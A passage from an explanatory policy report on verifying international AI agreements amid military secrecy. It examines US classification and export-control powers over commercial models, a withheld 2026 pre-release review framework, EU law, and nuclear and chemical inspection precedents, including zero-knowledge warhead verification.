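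This argument is difficult to refute, since almost any fact might matter when combined with others. But it can't justify secrecy by itself, because it would apply equally to electricity bills and job advertisements. A government that relies on it ought to be able to tell a trusted panel which facts combine, what a rival could conclude from them, and why the rival could not reach that conclusion without the inspectors. The point about storage is more specific and has a more obvious remedy, the early deletion that Baker and colleagues suggest.

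### Theft of the weights

American officials have been clearest about the risk of theft. The June 2026 order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It also subjects the government's own access to unreleased models to rules on cybersecurity, nondisclosure and "insider-risk", the danger that someone with authorized access will steal or leak something. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework requires high-security environments for these models and detailed logs of who uses them.

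If the United States is this careful with its own reviewers, it would presumably be more careful with foreign ones, some of whom might work for an intelligence service. A rival with a stolen copy of the model could also search it for weaknesses indefinitely.

But the risk of theft depends on who can access the model's weights, and inspectors can do a lot without that access. If the weights are already published, inspection adds no risk of theft. The government also accepts some additional risk when it sees a benefit. Cloud companies and military contractors already handle models, and the framework lets agencies examine them for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to other "trusted partners". It is unclear whether those partners might include foreign governments.

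### Why the access that reassures also exposes

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that countries seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive for everyone, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also teach a rival things that could help it win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In their view this is incomplete, because a country could always prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect everything.

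They describe it with a mathematical model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other tries to catch it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within a given period. G is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if its rival caught and punished it. S is the value of the agreement, which the state would lose by cheating. τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

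With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 13 and k = 0.2, the right side is 1.1. The left side reaches 1.1 when τ is 0.5, so inspectors need at least a 50 per cent chance of catching the cheat. This minimum is the transparency requirement, and it rises to about 61 per cent if success is more valuable, with G at 15.

There is also a maximum for τ, because the access that raises it gives the inspecting state information it could use in a conflict. Above that maximum, the state would gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows than by complying. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

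After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that had concealed his weapons programmes. The same service protected his life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors at these sites, which American leaders took as a sign of guilt. A government that refuses to open an AI data centre could likewise be hiding a violation, a weakness or something unrelated, and inspectors cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

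The severity of the trade-off depends partly on which other secrets are kept at the same site as the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect less difficulty where civilian firms own the relevant sites and those sites have no security role. This favours inspecting Model M's main training run, provided that the data centre does no classified work, but it offers little support for inspecting a classified network. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took a similar approach, with close monitoring of civilian reactors and centrifuge plants but no such monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

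They also suggest ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral third party could inspect the state and report only whether it had complied, although American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Better satellites and sensors can reduce the need for visits. Inspection equipment can also be designed to reveal only a single fact. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

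The theory doesn't explain every failure. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two adversaries must be open to a deal before it matters how the deal would be enforced. A state that doesn't want an AI agreement may use secrecy as an excuse to refuse one.

### How AI compares with other technologies

Daley also draws on Jane Vaynman's later work with Tristan Volpe on why inspection is harder for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which they call distinguishability, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which they call integration. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to reveal other information when the technology is widely used.

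Vaynman and Volpe applied these two measures to 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles became relatively easy to monitor in the 1970s, because by then they looked different from civilian space rockets and had few uses. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors in a civilian nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Prospects are worst for technologies that are used everywhere and whose military and civilian uses look alike, a combination they call the "dead zone".

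By the 1970s, both armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, but the United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. American officials knew that inspections could in principle establish what a spacecraft was for, but they were unwilling to reveal so much about their other systems.

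Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will also fall in the dead zone, and the models described in the first section support that prediction. The same weights can serve the public and a targeting system, so military and civilian uses are about as hard to tell apart as they can be for any technology.

But their prediction concerns limits on military AI, and a limit on large training runs could avoid part of the problem. If the rule covers every run above a certain size, inspectors only need to measure the run, and don't need to know whether the resulting model is for civilian or military use. The difficulty returns if the agreement exempts military runs, because a state could then call any forbidden run military. Integration would remain a problem either way, since a large data centre may serve many customers, including the defence ministry.

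Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of which ones they possess. For instance, states could agree not to carry out certain kinds of cyberattack. But a violation is discovered only after the damage, so this approach helps little if the goal is to stop a dangerous model from being built.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that improved sensors and software can also make the problem worse, because an AI system that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting other secrets from the same data. The inspected state responds by supplying less data. The inspectors become less certain and ask for more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires still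 more access.

The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show how a dispute over inspections can end. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Underground tests needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, but seismology did not determine how many. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

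Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that the information inspectors need should be separable from the secrets around it, by technical means as well as by the inspecting body's rules. It also means that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley wants the designers of a monitoring system to test what it reveals when someone repeats a question many times or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have begun to measure such leaks in a few narrow tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that the approach would hold up against a hostile state.

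Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful, arguing that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. The disagreement is partly about how much leakage is acceptable. Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable, and that no technical method can settle how much a government should tolerate. He also doubts that a country would accept monitoring at all if it believed a lead in AI would give it a lasting and decisive advantage.

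For Model M, a declared total of computing power would come close to meeting Daley's requirement. Hourly chip records would fail it, since the entries that support the total could also show a government borrowing chips in a crisis. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to judge against it. If a test shows that a model can break into a protected network, the inspector needs that result to verify the agreement and the defence ministry wants to protect it, so no filter can remove the military information and leave what the inspector needs.

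## What may governments keep secret about commercial models today?

A defence ministry may have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from Model M but lack the legal power to do so, because a private company made and owns the model. In the United States, classification rules give the government little power over weights that a company produced with its own money. Export controls give it much more, as Anthropic found in June 2026. In the European Union, regulators can already demand some of the evidence that inspectors would want, with exceptions for military use.

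### Can the United States classify a company's weights?

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying most American national-security information. An official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

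Model M's weights might well fit one of the categories, but the ownership test is harder to meet. If the company paid for the main training run and sells the result to the public, the government neither produced nor commissioned the weights, and a licence to use a copy doesn't make it their owner. The Pentagon's information-security manual treats contractors' independent research similarly. If the contractor worked without access to related classified information, officials generally cannot classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest or the contractor asks them to.

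A government lawyer would probably rely on the word "control", which the order defines as an agency's authority to regulate access to information. The Pentagon has that authority over the copy on its own network and over what it learns by running that copy. It could therefore classify its test results, the fact that a particular intelligence unit uses Model M, and any weights it had retrained on secret documents. It has no such authority over the copy in the company's data centre, so the same weights could be a trade secret there and part of a classified system on the Pentagon's network.

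If military information entered the main training run, for instance through the briefings promised in the 2025 Pentagon contracts, the developer could no longer claim to have worked independently. The government would then have a much better argument for classifying the resulting model. Companies that want a training run to stay open to inspection therefore have a reason to keep such information out of it.

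The order also lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new that meets the tests. The ownership test still applies, so the government could classify its own list of which commands use which models, but probably not a developer's list of its own chips.

### Nuclear data and patents

Nuclear information follows a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy. Such data are "born secret", meaning they are automatically secret from the moment someone creates them until the government releases them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law might restrict dangerous AI, points out that the rule extends to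 private and academic research.

No equivalent law covers AI. Mark and Scher find no standing authority for an agency to classify AI research, and they expect courts to require an explicit grant from Congress. The existing nuclear law would affect Model M only in unusual cases. If a weapons laboratory trained its copy on bomb designs, the altered weights could contain Restricted Data. If the public version produced a sound weapon design from open literature during a test, the Act, read literally, would make that answer and any inspection report that reproduced it secret, but would not obviously make the whole model secret.

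Mark and Scher offer the nuclear law as a precedent for classifying AI research, mainly to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors. If Congress copied it, verification would become much harder, because Model M's code and training methods would be secret well before the branching point. Congress could also copy the parts of the nuclear law that allow for international agreements. The government can declassify Restricted Data to help verify arms-control treaties. The 1954 Act bans exchanging such data with other countries, with some exceptions, until an international arrangement establishes enforceable safeguards.

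The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closer to imposing secrecy on private technology in general. If a defence agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner can order the inventor to keep it secret and can withhold the patent, even when the government has no stake in the invention. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation.

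However, the process starts with a patent application. Companies generally protect weights as trade secrets, and an application to patent a training method need not include the resulting model. The Act could stop a company from describing a new chip or algorithm it had tried to patent, but it gives the government no obvious way to impose secrecy on weights that the company never submitted.

### What a company may tell inspectors

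A new secrecy law would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court declined to treat as protected speech in a 1999 case about encryption. Training algorithms probably are protected, since engineers write, read and discuss them. These questions remain unsettled because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

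A ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Citing national security is not enough, and the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

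This argument is about publication, but it may also matter for inspections. The government could most easily restrict the weights, which inspectors have the least need to take away. A company's statement that it used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train Model M looks much more like speech, and an order forbidding the company to tell inspectors would presumably face the test for a prior restraint. This protection helps only a company that wants to cooperate. Staff with security clearances have also signed secrecy agreements, which courts have enforced.

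### June 2026: a secret threshold and an export order

The government can keep much about a commercial model secret without classifying its weights. For example, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (see the previous section) gave agencies 60 days to set up classified cyber tests, a secret threshold based on those tests, and a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. According to the Federal Register, nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or a requirement for approval before release.

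Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the president signed a memorandum telling national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. So the government was encouraging wider military use of commercial models while keeping secret the measure of one of their most sensitive abilities.

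A secret threshold may be workable inside one country, where officials can tell a developer privately that its model is covered. It would not work in an international agreement, because a government can't check whether a rival is obeying a limit without knowing what the limit is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests separating the rule, which would be public, from the tests, which would stay secret. Export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods remained classified. A published amount of training compute could serve as the public threshold for AI. Earlier American proposals used 10^26 FLOP and the EU uses 10^25, and Model M is above both.

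De Mooy treats a threshold on training computation only as a first screen. Developers can keep a training run just under the threshold, better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computation, and post-training can add abilities with too little extra computation to exceed it. An agreement would therefore still need tests of what models can do. Some of these tests might remain classified, and outside assessors with clearances could run those.

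The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, took the next step on 12 June. American export law covers privately owned technology and treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

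The bureau's directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and led Anthropic to disable both for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the non-profit's later lawsuit for government records. The complaint also alleges that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

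A foreign inspector working in San Francisco could not have sent Fable 5 any questions while the directive was in force. The government did not have to show that the model contained a military secret. An export order can therefore deny inspectors access to a civilian model even when the ownership test would stop the government from classifying it. American customers also lost access to the models, though, so such an order is hard to hide and expensive to maintain.

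On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said publicly that it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in early July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

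The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so the scheme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government made a request and that the company followed it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. An informal request could be a bigger problem for inspectors than an export order, because there might be no legal decision to challenge. Inspectors who relied on a developer's goodwill could also lose their access without learning why.

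### The framework and the lawsuit over it

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The text is unpublished, and public knowledge of it comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either, and that it excludes open models.

Officials reportedly also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. If so, reviewers would mostly see finished models and would not watch the training runs, though they could still ask about them. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about model design, training data and the results of adversarial tests. It also warns that government systems holding these details could attract attackers, a risk an international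 inspectorate would also face.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It said it was not asking for the classified tests or thresholds. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also called for the framework to be published in September. The government had handed over 132 pages by the middle of that month. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

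On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

| Records withheld | Date | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged communications |
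| A draft of an executive order on AI security, 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the 2015 law, commercial confidentiality |

The national-security ground is a surprising one for withholding the framework, because an official described the document as unclassified in August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, likewise reported that month that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The exemption applies only to properly classified records, so either the official was mistaken or somebody classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 permits officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official taking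 part or directing the work. The framework meets the ownership test because the government wrote it.

The 28 messages are more relevant to inspections. The government argues that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national-security purposes, and it now treats records based on those lists as national-security secrets. Something similar could happen if Model M's developer submitted its training records for review before release. The developer would still have its own copies, so an inspectorate would do better to get the records directly from the company than from the government.

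The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished in early November. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds for refusing were valid.

### Can companies share models with foreign governments?

Because the framework is being withheld, other countries don't know whether it limits their access to American models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the points that remained unresolved in October. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's analysis, so the two are not independent.) Foreign governments might count as trusted partners, or the framework might prevent companies from sharing models with them. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios,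 2026) says American allies outside the process have to guess how the framework will work.

Whether foreign governments can be trusted partners affects any plan for inspectors to test models before release. If they can, Washington would help choose which ones, and under the order they would wait until American agencies had examined the model. If they can't, a company that gave an international inspectorate early access might have to leave the framework. Leaving would be legal because participation is voluntary, but the company would know that the government had already used export controls against a competitor.

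After release, the framework matters less, because foreign testers can subscribe to the public version unless an export order forbids it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison because it already requires developers, including American ones, to account for large models to a public authority outside their own country. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so it can cover a military copy whose weights are identical to the public version's.

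The Act's military exemption covers a shared base model only if it is used "exclusively" for military purposes. If the company sells Model M to the European public, the Act still applies to it, even if an army also uses it. Similarly, under the Act's preamble, a system with both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, but this does not affect the armed forces' ability to use it for military purposes. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on the use, even when there is only one set of weights.

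Article 2(3) is about AI systems, meaning finished applications. The Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models inside them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as Model M's did. Model M's developer would have to keep technical documents that include the training compute, the training time, and information about the data and design, which the European Commission's AI Office could request. In some circumstances the Commission could also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and could request access to the source code.

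These documents cover much of what inspectors would need to know about the training run's size, data and methods. The main difference is that the Commission relies heavily on what the developer tells it, while arms-control inspectors would have to assume that the developer and its government might be lying together.

The EU AI Act deals with secrecy mainly by restricting what officials may do with information once they have it. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, source code and national-security interests, and to request only data they strictly need. It also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. An international inspectorate might not count as such a regulator, but the provision shows that a law can protect sensitive information and still let foreign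 officials see it.

A conflict could arise if the United States decided that Model M's training records were sensitive and prohibited the developer from sending them to Brussels. The European exclusion for military systems would not help the company, because the public version is not exclusively military. Unless the two governments reached a settlement, the company would have to disobey one of them or withdraw the model from the European market.

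### Article 346 and the Council of Europe convention

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives EU member states a further protection. A state does not have to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take necessary measures to protect those interests in connection with the arms trade, provided that the measures do not distort competition in products that are not specifically military.

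The word "considers" gives governments a lot of discretion, but the EU's Court of Justice has not accepted that citing security is enough. In 2012 the court ruled on a turntable that the Finnish military had bought for electronic measurements and that also had civilian uses. It held that such equipment could count as military only if its own characteristics showed that it had been specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes.

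That case was about public procurement, so it would apply to a dispute over AI only by analogy. On the same reasoning, the ordinary Model M would not become military equipment because an army bought access to it. There would be a much stronger case for treating a copy that the army had retrained on classified intelligence as military equipment. But the rule on withholding information is broader than the rule on arms, and a state might use it to protect some facts about the shared base model, such as a weakness that also affected its military version. The state would have to explain why disclosing those facts would endanger its essential interests. Neither a company nor the United States could invoke the article for itself.

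The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a separate convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law. Another paragraph excludes national defence altogether. Some nuclear agreements also exclude certain military activities, but they come with systems for inspecting civilian ones.

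"Related to" is a much looser test than "exclusively". A government could argue that Model M's entire main training run was related to national security because it expected the armed forces to use the result. The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would have little effect on Model M during training. It would apply more clearly to civilian uses after release, but it would still give foreign inspectors no right to see the weights or training records, because member countries only report to one another on how they have implemented it.

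## How have nuclear and chemical inspectors worked around military secrets?

For decades, governments have let nuclear and chemical inspectors work close to military secrets. They have protected those secrets by excluding the military activity from inspection, restricting what inspectors could see, or giving inspectors an instrument that revealed only a single result.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that writers on AI often confuse the two kinds of inspection these precedents come from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms-control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons. An agreement on civilian AI would have a similar purpose to the IAEA's work. But if Model M, the invented model from earlier sections, also ran on a classified network, inspectors would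 face the kind of secrets that arms-control negotiators had to deal with.

### Submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but it does not forbid them from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the committee that negotiated the IAEA's model inspection agreement (INFCIRC/153) had to provide for such uses, and it did so in paragraph 14.

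A state that wants to take uranium out of inspection for use in a submarine must tell the IAEA about the activity, promise not to make weapons from the material, and confirm that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material peacefully. The state and the agency agree when, or in what circumstances, normal inspections will stop. While they are stopped, the state reports the material's total quantity and composition. Inspections start again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must consent to the arrangement, but its consent covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The text quoted in Philippe (2014) rules out "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

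The navy can therefore keep the reactor's design and the submarine's movements secret. The paragraph guarantees the IAEA little more than a running total, which it may be unable to check until the fuel comes back, perhaps decades later. Philippe notes that specialists often call the paragraph the "NPT loophole", because a state could withdraw material for a submarine and use it for a bomb. Outside estimates put hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a single American submarine reactor. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as roughly enough for one weapon, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. (Baker later led the study of six verification layers described earlier.)

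No state appears to have completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Australia, which is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines from Britain and the United States under the 2021 AUKUS pact, was still negotiating one in June 2026. In *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), the three partners go beyond the paragraph's requirements by promising that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. As part of this, they plan to supply the reactors as sealed units, with fuel that Australia has no plant to process into weapons material.

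After five years, the secrecy of the talks on this exemption has itself become a dispute among states that cannot see what the negotiators are agreeing. China argues that all the agency's members should decide how it monitors such fuel. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that China raised the same objection in November 2026 over South Korea's planned submarines. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the AUKUS partners defend confidential talks and say the finished arrangement will go to the IAEA's board for "appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the board could reject it.

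### The American national-security exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the IAEA had been visiting. The agency's agreements focused on sites governments had declared. Its members responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and sample dust for traces of nuclear material.

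Wider access brought inspectors closer to unrelated secrets. The standard protocol protects these secrets through managed access, which means inspection under negotiated limits, such as covering equipment or restricting questions. A state can ask for limits to protect commercial information, for example, or knowledge that would help others build weapons. But the limits must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the state is hiding nothing.

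The American version, in force since 2009, goes further by letting the United States exclude any case in which the protocol would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to associated places and information. The United States alone decides what qualifies. States without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion.

An exclusion this broad lets a government shield almost anything it wants, and inspectors learn very little about what it covers. It does limited damage in the nuclear case because everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. According to Baker, the American offer to open civilian plants served a different purpose, easing fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The same clause would do far more damage in an AI agreement, because the states with the most advanced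 military AI would also be the ones whose training runs most needed checking.

Some evidence suggests that an inspectorate can keep commercial and state secrets. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. The agency was assessing itself, and undetected spying would not have shown up in the report. But governments, which had a strong interest in noticing leaks, had not complained either.

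### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, brought inspectors into commercial factories because many chemicals used in weapons also have civilian uses. Its confidentiality annex requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to request only the minimum information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. An inspected state may take further steps to protect secrets as long as it demonstrates compliance. Inspectors can also set their analysis equipment to report only chemicals that match a library of relevant substances, so that a company's other products stay secret.

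The convention also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, but they can monitor traffic leaving the site while they wait.

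Once inspectors are inside, the host can limit what they see and test, which is called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present, or have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If the host keeps inspectors out of a place, it has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

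The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections are probably the most carefully designed compromise between inspection and military secrecy in any treaty. But no state appears to have requested such an inspection in the convention's nearly 30 years, although the OPCW has practised them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* reports that states have historically not used this right when a great power protects the suspected violator. For example, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017, four years after Syria joined the convention, but other members pursued the matter through special investigations rather than a challenge inspection. Russia was shielding Syria at the UN Security Council at the time.

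The United States also weakened the right before anyone could use it. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention allows no refusal. The law also prevents inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

### Two missiles with similar first stages

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The two had similar first stages, the large lower sections that lift a missile off the ground.

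Accounts differ on how similar the missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the whole missiles as externally identical, while *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a Help Net Security report on that paper, says that only the first stage was identical. The treaty allowed a permitted missile to have one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided the state made nothing similar to the banned missile's other stage. The Soviet Union could therefore keep producing a stage that looked like part of an SS-20, but not the full set of stages needed for one.

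The Soviet Union moved SS-25s to some former SS-20 bases and kept them in closed canisters. American inspectors wanted to be sure that the canisters did not contain SS-20s, but the Soviet military would not let them examine the warheads, so the inspectors used a neutron detector. The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons that pass through the canister wall, and the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's one. By comparing the pattern with earlier measurements of a known missile, inspectors could tell which type a canister held without learning how the warheads worked.

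American and Soviet inspectors also monitored each other's missile factories without entering them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams inspected anything leaving through the gates that was large enough to hold a banned missile, and used fences and sensors to check that nothing left another way.

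This combination kept warhead designs and production lines secret and still gave strong assurance about declared sites. Baker finds no known major failure in the treaty's verification system. The one serious allegation of secret cheating came 26 years after the treaty took effect, when the United States, which later withdrew from the treaty, accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Permanent monitoring was expensive, though, and the New START treaty of 2010 did without it, reportedly because it had also proved of limited use.

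### Instruments that show only pass or fail

Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their shape. They couldn't tell through the cover whether an object was a real warhead, so if a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Detailed radiation measurements would expose a dummy, but they would also reveal a good deal about how a real warhead is built.

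An information barrier is a device that takes such measurements and hides them from everyone. A computer inside a sealed box checks a few agreed features, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether it contains more than a set amount. It then turns on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on these devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

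Both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. Each side would like to examine the box privately just before the measurement, but then the other could not be sure that the examiner had not altered it. No treaty appears to have used an information barrier to check warheads in this way.

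In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The host fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors on the far side. Suppose that a genuine warhead adds 300, 500 and 800 counts to three detectors. (These numbers are invented.) The pattern would reveal something about the design, so the host secretly sets the detectors beforehand to 700, 500 and 200. In general, if a genuine warhead adds nᵢ counts to detector i, the host chooses a common total N and starts that detector at

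N − nᵢ

A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to 1,000. A dummy that adds 300, 400 and 800 leaves the middle detector at 900, and the inspector notices. Real counts vary randomly, so the host also varies the starting values so that this variation reveals nothing about the warhead.

The host could cheat by starting the middle detector at 600. The host must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses one for the object under test and the other for a reference warhead known to be genuine. If the host has rigged one set to suit the dummy, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of using it on the reference warhead, where the middle detector will end at 1,100. Over five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

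Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated it with arrangements of metal cubes. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles and had no electronics to tamper with. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later tested a related technique that could also distinguish isotopes, different forms of the same element. These experiments used stand-ins for warheads. A real inspection would need a reference warhead that both sides accepted as genuine, perhaps one taken at random from a missile on active duty, since a state would be unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence.

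### Biological weapons

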